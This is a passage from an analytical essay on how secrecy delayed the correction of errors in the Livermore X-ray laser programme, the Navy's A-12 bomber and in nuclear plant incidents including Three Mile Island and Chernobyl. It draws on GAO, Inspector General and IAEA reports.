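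A weapon of this kind also has to be bright. Brightness is the power in the beam divided by the solid angle it spreads into, or B = P/Ω. At a distance R the beam covers an area of ΩR², so the power reaching each square metre of a missile is B/R². An instrument that reads the power ten times too high makes the weapon look ten times brighter than it is. A beam that spreads ten times as wide as expected covers a hundred times the area and is a hundred times dimmer.

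Livermore tested the idea by setting off bombs under the Nevada desert. The tests measured the beam's total power, wavelength and spread, and when it started and stopped, according to *SDI Program* (1986), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office. One instrument recorded both the power and the timing.

A test in November 1980 appeared to produce an X-ray laser beam. In a speech in March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) grew out of that speech. Historians disagree about how much the X-ray laser influenced him. The instruments failed in another test later in March, but Livermore repeated the experiment on December 16, 1983, and again reported a beam.

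### The reflectors that glowed

The instrument measured the beam's power indirectly, by recording how brightly reflectors made of the metal beryllium shone when the beam struck them. Soon after the December test, George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, pointed out in a memo that the bomb would also heat the reflectors and make them glow. Livermore had not measured that glow separately, so nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser.

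Los Alamos, the older of the two bomb-design laboratories, put a laser into one of its own tests in August 1984. It measured the output differently and saw little or no lasing. Livermore tested again in March 1985 and at first judged the result a great success. Los Alamos physicists then found that the bomb had heated oxygen in the reflectors, and that the oxygen's glow made up part of the signal.

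GAO found that Livermore briefed the Pentagon's SDI office on its results in June 1985 and returned in July with revised figures. The correction came roughly a year and a half after Maenchen's memo.

Accounts differ on how serious the error was. Some histories suggest that the tests may never have produced a laser beam. GAO interviewed every critic the Los Angeles Times had named, and none doubted that lasing had occurred, but they questioned the laser's power. The Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory, denied any "design flaw", but it also told Congress that the laser pulse "interacts strongly with the measuring device". GAO agreed that there was no design flaw but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document, so readers without a clearance could not check its conclusion.

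Livermore planned another test for December 1985, at a cost of $30 million. That November, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’* objected that the laboratory was going ahead rather than waiting six months to a year for a new measuring device. The newspaper's *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test* reported the members' request that the government wait. Its *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon saw "no reason to postpone". GAO later agreed with the Pentagon.

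Livermore replaced the beryllium with hydrogen gas, and the December test showed at most a tenth of the output that theory required. A test in September 1986 suggested that the designers had learned to focus the beam, but another in April 1987 showed that they had not.

Scientists and managers treated the faulty readings more like an ordinary error than one they wanted to protect. A Livermore scientist spotted the problem, a rival laboratory confirmed it, and the managers reported new figures to their sponsor. But the new figures did not slow the programme. The Department of Energy classified the total budget for 1986, but the Los Angeles Times put spending at more than $100 million a year. GAO reported that the SDI office was adding $20 million for Livermore's X-ray laser that year, and that the Pentagon wanted to transfer another $62 million to the weapons laboratories, most of it for the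 same purpose. Funding reportedly peaked at $349 million in 1987.

Officials justified the increase by arguing that a Soviet X-ray laser could destroy American satellites, and that the department could judge Soviet work on one only by doing the research itself. By that reasoning, a disappointing test was no reason to stop. The budget passed in 1988 ended development of the laser as a weapon. In July 1992 the department cancelled the last scheduled test under a new policy that limited nuclear tests to improving the safety and reliability of weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992).

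### Teller's letters and Woodruff's replies

On December 22, 1983, six days after the second apparent success, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports that Woodruff then drafted a letter changing the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", which implied a looser match, and stating that the laser was not ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, said he would prefer that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff did not. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who already knew the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

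A year later Teller made larger claims. On December 28, 1984 he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, mainly about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". Livermore had begun experiments on components but had not yet conducted a nuclear test of Super-Excalibur, which was still mostly theory.

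In his draft reply, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He wrote that even the original Excalibur would not reach its intended brightness that century on the current budget. Reaching it sooner would take about $150 million a year for several years, and a complete weapon would cost several billion dollars more. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, this time because in it he discussed money with an official outside the normal budget process.

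Woodruff could still speak to officials in person. He met Keyworth in February 1984, and a year later he spent about two hours with Nitze, going through Teller's letter in detail but leaving nothing in writing. He did not discuss the laser with McFarlane. In April 1985 Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong because of an instrument error. Woodruff tried to meet Casey after that briefing but could not get a meeting.

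GAO only partly supported Woodruff. It confirmed that he had written the letters and that Batzel had discouraged him from sending them. But it found that Livermore's official statements, some of them by Woodruff, resembled most of the claims he objected to. In January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, he circulated a memo that described two of the three results as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". That was stronger than Teller's phrase, although Woodruff added that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. In early 1985 he wrote in a draft that stayed inside Livermore that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept".

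GAO compared Teller's statements with the official ones without checking whether the official ones were correct, so it showed only that Teller and the managers had said similar things. The managers began mentioning Super-Excalibur's higher goal shortly after Teller's letters, so his optimism may have influenced theirs. The unclassified report also replaces the disputed dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so the public cannot judge how far off Teller's forecasts were. In 1989 Representative Pete Stark called the report "misleading, and biased" and asked for a retraction. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

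The Department of Energy had carried out its own inquiry in 1987. It appointed George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. The officials who received the advice told Foster that they had not felt misled. That is weak evidence, because few officials would want to admit they had believed a bad forecast.

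A memo from the time is more persuasive. On June 11, 1985, hours before Teller was due to see Reagan, Keyworth (1985), in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*, warned the White House chief of staff about "rather startling claims" for the laser and noted that its feasibility was uncertain. Batzel had been right that Keyworth would discount Teller's enthusiasm. But Teller then met the president for about a quarter of an hour, and no minutes of the meeting have turned up. Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller had reported on missile defence research, and that the bad news was Congress cutting its funds.

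### What Woodruff lost

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985, just after *Science* magazine reported that Livermore had calibrated its instruments badly. He told reporters that the two events were "absolutely unconnected", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*. In April 1987 he gave his reasons for resigning in a grievance to the president of the University of California, which ran the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes him as saying that staying on would have lent his technical credibility to Teller's and Wood's claims. He alleged that after he resigned, Batzel downgraded him to an entry-level analyst's post and ordered that he get no visible assignments.

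The university called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". A member of its employee relations staff had suggested in a memo that officials advise Woodruff to "perfect" his grievance, which would make it too bureaucratic to "sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*. An unknown person mailed the grievance and the memo to a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI, and the group gave them to the newspaper. Woodruff confirmed that the documents were genuine but called their release "totally inappropriate". He would not say which technical claims he disputed, because they were "legitimately classified".

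The leak prompted Representative George Brown to summon Woodruff to Washington to meet congressional leaders, as Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Critic Called to Washington* reported, and to ask GAO to investigate. Woodruff had pursued his complaint inside the system for two years, but it got an outside investigation only after a congressman took it up. This fits Kantrowitz's expectation that political strength would settle such disputes in a secret project. Other scientists at the laboratory could also see how Woodruff had suffered for dissenting. Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reported that the energy secretary, John Herrington, went to Livermore in July 1988 and cautioned weapons scientists against airing their disagreements in public.

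A new director later gave Woodruff a post in treaty verification. Woodruff left for Los Alamos in 1990 and told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that "of course" the dispute had something to do with his leaving.

### What outside physicists could check

Physicists without clearances could check much of the argument for the laser. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays, so the weapon could hit a missile only above a certain height. In 1984 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, pointed out that the Soviet Union could build rockets that finished burning below that height. The defence would then have to find and hit many separate warheads. Kantrowitz meant his uncoupled open programmes to answer such questions.

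Outsiders could not check how bright the laser was or might become. Supporters of Super-Excalibur answered the criticism by claiming that it would be bright enough to burn through the atmosphere, but only people with clearances could see the calculations behind that claim.

The American Physical Society, the professional body for physicists in the United States, assembled a panel to study directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. The co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate, and Kumar Patel, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. The government gave the members access to classified information, and they set out to write a report that anyone could read.

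Getting the report released took seven months, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. In September 1986 the panel submitted a text it believed was unclassified, but in December the SDI office replied that it considered about half the text classified. Members and officials went through it paragraph by paragraph, and the members replaced many disputed passages with their own calculations or with references to published work. Lawyers and officials from several departments then read it. In March 1987 the panel received a version with cuts it found unacceptable, and Patel negotiated some of the material back in. The society published the report on April 23.

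The panel was specific about most of the weapons. In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis estimated that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. They thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research even to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work.

The panel had much less to say about the bomb-driven laser. Its grant proposal had ruled out evaluating nuclear pumping because it was "an inherently classified subject", although a subcommittee did review progress on it. The main section on X-ray lasers takes up about two pages of a report of more than four hundred. It concludes that Livermore had demonstrated the laser but that nobody had proved it could be militarily useful. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff at Livermore, had said almost exactly the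 same in public in 1985, so the public learned little new from the independent review about the most disputed weapon.

The panel may have learned more than it could print. But the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization said in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) that the study had identified "basically no new issues". If so, insiders already knew about the problems, and the study's main achievement was to inform everyone else. The organization also planned to use the report as a benchmark for progress, but complained that the text contained no analysis to support the estimate of a decade.

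Publication also let the panel's opponents dispute its report openly. According to Park (1987), in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the only technical challenge came from Wood and from Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos. Teller complained that the society had refused to publish the SDI scientists' arguments, and Bloembergen quoted and answered this complaint in *Letters*. In November 1987 *Physics Today* printed a debate (Bloembergen, Patel and Canavan, 1987) in which Canavan said he had found ten inconsistencies in the report. Readers could compare the two sides for themselves, which they could not do with Teller's letters and Woodruff's drafts.

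### A rival laboratory as a critic

Scientists at Los Alamos did much of what a competing university group does in open science. They doubted a result, repeated the measurement with a different instrument and found a specific cause for the false signal. They had the skill and the clearances to do this, and they had a motive because Los Alamos competed with Livermore for weapons work. For the faulty readings, their work was a reasonable substitute for open criticism.

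Los Alamos could correct Livermore's measurements, but it had no standing to tell Congress or the president that Livermore's forecasts were too hopeful. A Los Alamos official reportedly warned Miller that Livermore's managers were losing credibility by failing to stand up to Teller and Wood, but he could not publish the complaint. The University of California managed both laboratories for the Department of Energy, so neither was independent of the department that funded the laser. GAO described the critics as programme participants or peer reviewers, not outsiders, and found that they generally supported the research. Canavan's attack on the physicists' study also shows that Los Alamos was not united against the programme.

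### How much secrecy explains

Batzel did not need security rules to make his decision, since managers in unclassified organisations also stop subordinates from contradicting a famous colleague in writing. Several officials heard Woodruff's view anyway. But secrecy kept him from publishing the competing figures, as a university physicist could have, or even telling a reporter what the argument was about.

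Scientists and officials can also oversell a project without secrecy. In the same memo that warned about Teller, Keyworth praised Livermore's free-electron laser, which makes light by sending a beam of electrons through a varying magnetic field. He called it one of two "breakthroughs" that could allow a demonstration of SDI's feasibility by 1988 or 1989. Two years later Bloembergen and colleagues reported that such lasers had reached a peak power of about a megawatt at the relevant wavelength. A weapon needed between a hundred thousand and a million times as much. Greater openness about the free-electron laser had not made Keyworth cautious, but it allowed the panel to publish the size of the gap. The panel published no such figure for the X-ray laser.

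The experiments were also slow. Livermore openly discussed a second X-ray laser, which was powered by an ordinary laser instead of a bomb. When the group presented its results at a conference in October 1984, it had evidence from more than 100 shots, according to Physics Today's *Livermore group reports soft x-ray laser*. The bomb-driven programme carried out about ten tests in total, each of which destroyed the apparatus. So few tests would have delayed the correction even if every result had been public, and no university could have repeated the experiment.

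Maenchen could find the fault without another nuclear test because he knew how the detector worked and asked what else might make beryllium glow. Many physicists outside the weapons laboratories could have asked the same question if Livermore had been free to publish a description of the instrument. Publication would have shown a rival something about American test methods, but nobody seems to have weighed that loss against the harm of another year of wrong readings.

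## The A-12 aircraft: bad news and money behind special access

The disputed facts in the Navy's A-12 programme were monthly cost reports, which any trained cost analyst could read if the Navy allowed it, unlike the physical measurements at Livermore, which few people could interpret. The A-12 Avenger II was a carrier-based bomber meant to avoid detection by radar. The Navy started work on it in 1984 and cancelled it in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown. By then the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on it, according to GAO.

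### How special access works

Under Executive Order 13526, only a few senior officials, such as the defense secretary, may create a special access programme. They must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary clearances will not protect it. Even a person with a Top Secret clearance must then be "read in", which means the programme approves them by name and briefs them on its rules.

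Congress funds these programmes through the defence budget, but the published version shows at most a code name or a total, with the details in a classified annex. The Pentagon must report on them each year to the defence committees. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive the full report and inform only the chairman and the senior opposition member of each committee. Most members of Congress therefore vote on the funding without knowing what it is for.

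Intelligence agencies can have even more freedom. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) quote a GAO official who said in 2001 that his office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s. They also cite a rule that lets agencies skip open competition for a contract if advertising their needs would compromise national security.

Special access also shuts out people inside the Pentagon. Wayne Abba worked in an office that checked contractors' cost reports on large weapons contracts and warned senior managers about overruns. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) recalls that his office could not review the A-12 because the programme was too highly classified. Every quarter the Navy sent copies of the A-12 cost reports to the defense secretary's staff, who stored them under special access rules.

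### The warnings about cost

In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop the A-12 and build eight aircraft for flight tests. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) sets out the terms. The target cost was $3.981 billion, and a profit of $398 million brought the target price to $4.379 billion. If costs exceeded the target, the government and the companies would share the excess 60/40 until the price reached a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The companies would pay for everything above that.

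Debbie D'Angelo, the Navy's lead cost analyst on the A-12, had full access. She used a standard index that divides the planned cost of completed work by its actual cost. By late 1990 the A-12's index was 0.71, meaning that each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. An index covering the whole contract changes slowly, so when performance is getting worse, one covering recent months usually gives a better forecast. D'Angelo calculated both, but her office put only the lowest estimate in its written reports. Her supervisor, quoted in a teaching case from IMA, an accountants' association, explained that this gave the programme manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". The manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, at times reported figures even lower than hers.

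Tom Hafer, a budget analyst for the Pentagon's comptroller, visited McDonnell Douglas in August 1989 and found that it had not started production or finished even half the tooling. He sent the programme about six pages of questions. Elberfeld's office cited special access and refused to send him the written answers, so Hafer had to read them there without taking notes. D'Angelo was under orders not to discuss the figures with him, but she nodded slightly when he worked out what they meant. Hafer drafted a budget decision that reflected the overrun, but the comptroller withdrew it after the Navy and senior Pentagon officials objected.

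In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft, including the A-12. Gary Christle, who headed Abba's office, got access to the cost reports only because of this review. One of his analysts was given access to the programme on March 26, 1990 and told him the same day that the contract was a disaster. Christle checked the data and had reported by the next day that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least a billion dollars.

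John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard this on April 4. He thought Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors. Christle was new to the data only because the programme had excluded his office, so its secrecy also gave Betti a reason to doubt the warning.

Officials mentioned a possible overrun to Cheney at briefings on March 28 and April 5 but did not emphasise it. On April 26 he told Congress that the programme "appears to be reasonably well-handled at this point". According to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, he also forecast that development would stay within the ceiling.

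Elberfeld gave differing accounts of when the contractors first admitted the problem. On May 10 he told his superiors that the companies had acknowledged on April 25, the day before Cheney's testimony, that they were "at or over ceiling". He later told investigators that they had first admitted a strong likelihood of an overrun on May 4. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the companies gave formal notice that they could not absorb the overrun, the first flight would be late and the aircraft would miss some of its specifications.

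| Date | Whose figure | Cost of development (ceiling $4.78 billion) | Schedule and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1988 | Contract | $3.98 billion target | First flight in June 1990 |
| Early 1989 | D'Angelo | $4.58 billion, or about $5 billion at worst | First flight at least three months late |
| Summer 1989 | D'Angelo | More than $200 million over the ceiling | More than 3,800 pounds overweight |
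| Autumn 1989 | Hafer | At least $500 million over | One or two years late |
| March 1990 | Christle | At least $1 billion over | One year late (disputed) |
| April 26, 1990 | Cheney | Within the ceiling | First flight by early 1991 |
| June 1, 1990 | Contractors | Over by more than they could absorb | First flight in December 1991 |
| January 1991 | Navy and contractors | $7.5 billion (Navy), $5.4 billion (contractors) | First flight in September 1992, 8,000 pounds overweight |

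The final costs come from GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material*, and the final weight from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). The Department of Defense Inspector General said Hafer forecast a one-year delay, while IMA says two years. The Inspector General also said Christle found a delay of at least a year, but the Pentagon's research director replied that Christle's analysis had not covered the schedule.

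Cheney refused to rescue the contractors, complaining that nobody could tell him how much more the aircraft would cost. The Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991, and the lawsuits that followed lasted until 2014.

### What the Beach inquiry blamed

The Navy's own inquiry, led by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, collected about 9,000 documents and interviewed 60 people. Beach concluded in November 1990 that the existing controls could have identified the problems if officials had used them properly. He found that the contractors should have reported their rising costs, that Elberfeld had been unreasonably optimistic, and that two admirals above him had failed to supervise the contract or pass on what they knew. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), he accused the companies of, at best, "a plain lack of objectivity".

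Secrecy directly caused some of the damage. It kept Christle's office out for more than two years and hampered Hafer. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the programme skipped a routine data report to Navy headquarters because the computer used to prepare it was in a building without security approval. In January 1990, members of a Pentagon cost group visiting General Dynamics had to hand over their notes for a security check. One set went missing, and the company then decided the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes.

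The fixed-price contract, whose structure and payment rules did not depend on secrecy, gave the companies a separate reason to hide bad news. The Navy paid them monthly for up to 80 per cent of their costs, and had to reduce the payments once anyone officially forecast that costs would exceed the ceiling. Government auditors later found that McDonnell Douglas had prepared such a forecast on April 5, 1990, but had not used it in its payment requests. According to Abba, the company was still assuring Betti on April 13 that costs would stay within the ceiling. The auditors calculated that the two companies had been overpaid by $227 million, and referred the matter to criminal investigators. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the Pentagon's procurement director called it "mistaken" to use fixed-price contracts to guarantee the A-12's cost, performance and schedule.

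Career incentives also discouraged people from reporting bad news, even without secrecy. In May 1990 Elberfeld suggested a candid briefing for Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of acquisition. Rear Admiral John Calvert resisted, reportedly because Cann "may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld kept quiet at the next meeting with Cann. He later lost a promotion to admiral. According to IMA, congressional investigators found that D'Angelo and Hafer, who had been right, also suffered, with both receiving lower performance ratings. Christle, however, won a medal.

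This kind of optimism is common among managers of defence contracts, who often claim that a contract will recover from a cost overrun. Christensen, in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, cites a Pentagon review of more than 500 contracts, which found that recovery is highly unlikely once the work is 15 per cent complete.

Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed the discovery more than it caused the failure. With ordinary access, Christle's office could probably have seen the overrun by July 1989, when D'Angelo did, about eight months before the office was cleared into the programme. It is less certain that anyone would have acted, since Betti had Christle's figure for eight weeks and did little with it. But an office that had tracked the programme for a long time would have been harder to dismiss. The overrun resembles one of Kantrowitz's cherished errors, because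 the A-12 was the Navy's top aviation priority and admitting its true cost threatened the programme.

### Bribes for classified contracts

The A-12 inquiries found poor judgement and suspect billing. Randy Cunningham, a Republican congressman from California, was corrupt in the narrow sense of taking bribes. He sat on the House subcommittee that funds defence and on the House Intelligence Committee. In November 2005 he pleaded guilty to taking at least $2.4 million, mostly from defence contractors.

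One of them, Mitchell Wade, bought Cunningham's house for far more than it was worth and let him use a yacht. In return, Cunningham added money to spending bills for work that suited Wade's company, and pressed Pentagon officials to give the company the contracts. Some of this money was in the classified parts of the bills. Other members could read those parts only in a secure room, and rival firms and reporters could not read them at all.

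The Intelligence Committee hired an outside lawyer to investigate. He found that Cunningham had taken advantage of the secrecy and pressured committee staff to help him get items into classified bills. The committee had the clearances to question these requests, but its staff would have found it hard to refuse Cunningham because he was a member.

The scheme came to light in 2005, when a newspaper reporter looking through public records of property sales noticed that Wade had resold the house at a loss of $700,000. Cunningham's case shows how secrecy can protect a corrupt bargain, but one case cannot show that bribery is more common in secret programmes or that it spreads through them. Cunningham also steered unclassified money, and contractors bribe officials in open programmes too.

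### Two secret programmes that worked

Lockheed developed the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, under the same kind of secrecy as the A-12. It first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. Lockheed had first tested the stealth design on two small demonstrators, both of which crashed, and saved time by using engines and flight controls from existing aircraft. The A-12's contractors had little experience with the composite materials they needed, and allowed nine months from design to assembly when fourteen was normal. Since both aircraft were secret, these differences explain more of the A-12's failure than secrecy does.

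CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, began as an Air Force project in the 1950s. The project was classified, but its managers reported the details to Congress. The Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, distrusted unproven technology and was under pressure to cut spending, so he required his approval even for experimental models. The project's staff then proposed cancelling it publicly and restarting it secretly under the CIA, whose director could spend money without producing receipts. President Eisenhower apparently approved the plan in a note on the back of an envelope. About a dozen attempts failed before a capsule came back from orbit in August 1960, and the photographs that followed were very valuable to American intelligence.

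### Why secrecy might help a new idea

Joseph and Poznansky use CORONA to illustrate a mathematical model of why secret agencies sometimes produce radical inventions. The model has two actors, a researcher with an idea and a manager who decides whether to adopt it. The researcher can drop the idea or ask permission for a pilot study. In a secret agency, she can also run the study without telling the manager. The study improves the idea and gives an imperfect signal of how useful it will be.

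Each step carries a political cost, such as blame for waste or for harming people. Whoever authorises the step pays the full cost, and the other person pays only a fraction of it, x. Suppose that the study costs k, that putting the idea into use costs c, and that the chance of a result good enough to persuade the manager is λ. Let V be the expected value of the idea if that happens. The manager refuses an open study when

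λ(V − c) < k.

The researcher runs a secret one when

λ(V − xc) > k.

She is willing to go further because the manager will take most of the blame for the final decision. For example, suppose V = 10, c = 6, k = 2, λ = 0.3 and x = 0.25. The manager expects to gain 1.2 from the study, which is less than its cost of 2, so he refuses. The researcher expects to gain 2.55, so she goes ahead. Both have the same goals and face the same costs, but only the secret agency tests the idea.

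The model also predicts that the manager will choose not to look, even if looking is free. If he finds a study he cannot defend, he has to stop it and gains nothing. If he stays ignorant, he bears a quarter of its cost, or 0.5, but keeps the expected gain of 1.2.

CORONA fits this only loosely. Eisenhower approved the project in advance, so nobody surprised him with the results of a hidden study. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had also changed American opinion of what satellites could do. Joseph and Poznansky accept that the period after Sputnik is effectively a separate case. Quarles's refusals are better evidence because they show a more open organisation holding back a valuable idea.

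Their other main case, MKULTRA, is closer to the model and much uglier. In 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, let the chemist Sidney Gottlieb research mind control with almost no oversight. Gottlieb's team gave people LSD without their knowledge. One of those people, Frank Olson, reportedly jumped to his death from a hotel window in the following weeks. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgement in a letter but did not widen the investigation. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the methods were too unpredictable to use. Joseph and Poznansky take this as a sign that he reported honestly, but the failure took a long time to discover, and the experiments harmed people in the meantime.

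The model contradicts Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy hinders new ideas, especially ambitious ones. In the model, secrecy helps the ideas that are too risky or disreputable for a manager to approve. Both can be right about different ideas. Hiding a study may help a researcher a lot if the main obstacle is a veto, but it helps little if the researcher needs outside experts.

The model and the A-12 case do not conflict on eliminating errors. The model ends when the manager decides whether to use the idea, and it works best when the researcher cares a great deal about the harm a failed project would do. The A-12's contractors had the opposite incentive, because the Navy would cut their monthly payments if they admitted an overrun. By 1988 the programme was also well past a cheap pilot study. A government could accept the model's argument and let researchers test strange ideas in private, with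 firm limits on experiments on people. Before signing a $4.8 billion contract, it could still require an independent cost office to see the figures.

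## Nuclear power plants: sharing failures among operators but not with the public

A nuclear operator may need to hear about a fault at another company's plant before the same fault appears in its own, whereas the A-12's overseers needed figures from only one programme. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up a private institute that collects reports of failures and passes them to the rest of the industry and the government regulator, but not to the public. The institute is a large trial of sharing information only with colleagues and overseers. Two earlier warnings, one American and one Soviet, had failed to reach the people who needed them.

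### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In this type of reactor, pumps circulate water at such high pressure that it doesn't boil. The valve should open if the pressure gets too high, then close. Because it stayed open, water escaped and the pressure dropped. Some of the remaining water turned to steam, which pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the level. Their gauge showed a full system while the reactor was losing water, so they stopped the emergency pumps that were refilling it. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor had been running at low power, and its core was not damaged.

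Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, had sold similar ones to other utilities. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, company engineer Joe Kelly sent round a polite memo on November 1, 1977, suggesting that the company tell its customers. Frank Walters, from the separate department responsible for procedures and operator training, replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the company's head of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo. In a deposition in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, Dunn agreed that he and Kelly had been discussing the problem before Kelly wrote his memo.

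The warning had still not reached the operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, when the same kind of valve stuck open on March 28, 1979. They cut back the emergency pumps, as the Davis-Besse crew had done. But this reactor had been running at almost full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former Davis-Besse shift supervisor recalls recognising the fault from a diagram on the television news that Saturday. He could not believe that the staff at Three Mile Island had not known what happened at his plant.

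Nobody had classified the Davis-Besse event as secret, but the engineers who understood it worked in one department, and the people who could change the operators' instructions worked in another and disagreed with them. In Kantrowitz's terms this was probably an ordinary error, since correcting it would have taken little effort and no powerful person seems to have had much to lose. It still went uncorrected for eighteen months. Openness would have helped only if somebody at Three Mile Island had found the event among many others and seen that it applied to their plant.

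### The control rods at Ignalina

In 1983, the Soviet Union learned of a more dangerous fault in the RBMK, a type of reactor it used at Chernobyl in Ukraine and at several other plants. The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes a translation of the findings of a later Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg.

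Operators slow a reactor's chain reaction by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, and speed it up by withdrawing them. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so this made the rod more effective over its full travel. But when an operator withdrew a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down again, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. With less water to absorb neutrons, the reaction in the lower core sped up for the first few seconds. An emergency shutdown could set off this effect in many channels at once, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

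The size of the effect depended on how much absorber was already in the core. Operators tracked this as the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still inserted. Research after the Chernobyl accident found that with a margin of about 30, an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, the permitted minimum, a shutdown had only a weak effect in the first six seconds. With 7, it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds. Another flaw in the reactor made any surge worse. In some conditions, the reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam, and the faster reaction then boiled more water.

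Physicists measured the rod effect in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the scientific supervisor for this type of reactor, described the danger in a letter dated December 23 and added that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Experts proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many operators could withdraw completely until the redesign was done.

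The design institute responded with its own letter on February 2, 1984. It recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the rods, which numbered 211 in the newer reactors, and keep the others at least half a metre into the core. Shteynberg's commission later pointed out that this would still have allowed a margin of three to five, far below the legal minimum. The institute told every plant with an RBMK that it intended to impose restrictions, but it never did, and the advisory group concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many who knew of the effect believed the conditions that made it dangerous would never occur.

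The operators were apparently never told, even though their plants had been informed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documents did not mention that the emergency system could work in reverse. A Soviet court had convicted him over the accident, so he had a reason to blame the designers. But the IAEA advisers also found that the designers' recommendations never got into the plants' operating instructions. Both accounts can be true if managers received the letters but did not pass them on.

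Some information had also been withheld more deliberately. In November 1975, an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed the accident on a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. Shteynberg's commission reported that by 1976 a group set up by the responsible ministry had understood that the reactor's design was at fault and had recommended work on a faster shutdown system. Operators at other plants did not learn the real causes. Dyatlov says they received new rules, including the minimum margin of 15, but thought these were meant to keep power even across the core. The designers had not explained the safety reason for the minimum, so operators could not judge how dangerous it was to go below it.

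On April 26, 1986, the Chernobyl crew tested whether a turbine could power some of the pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and the crew had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep it running. When they began the shutdown, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably a decisive factor, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

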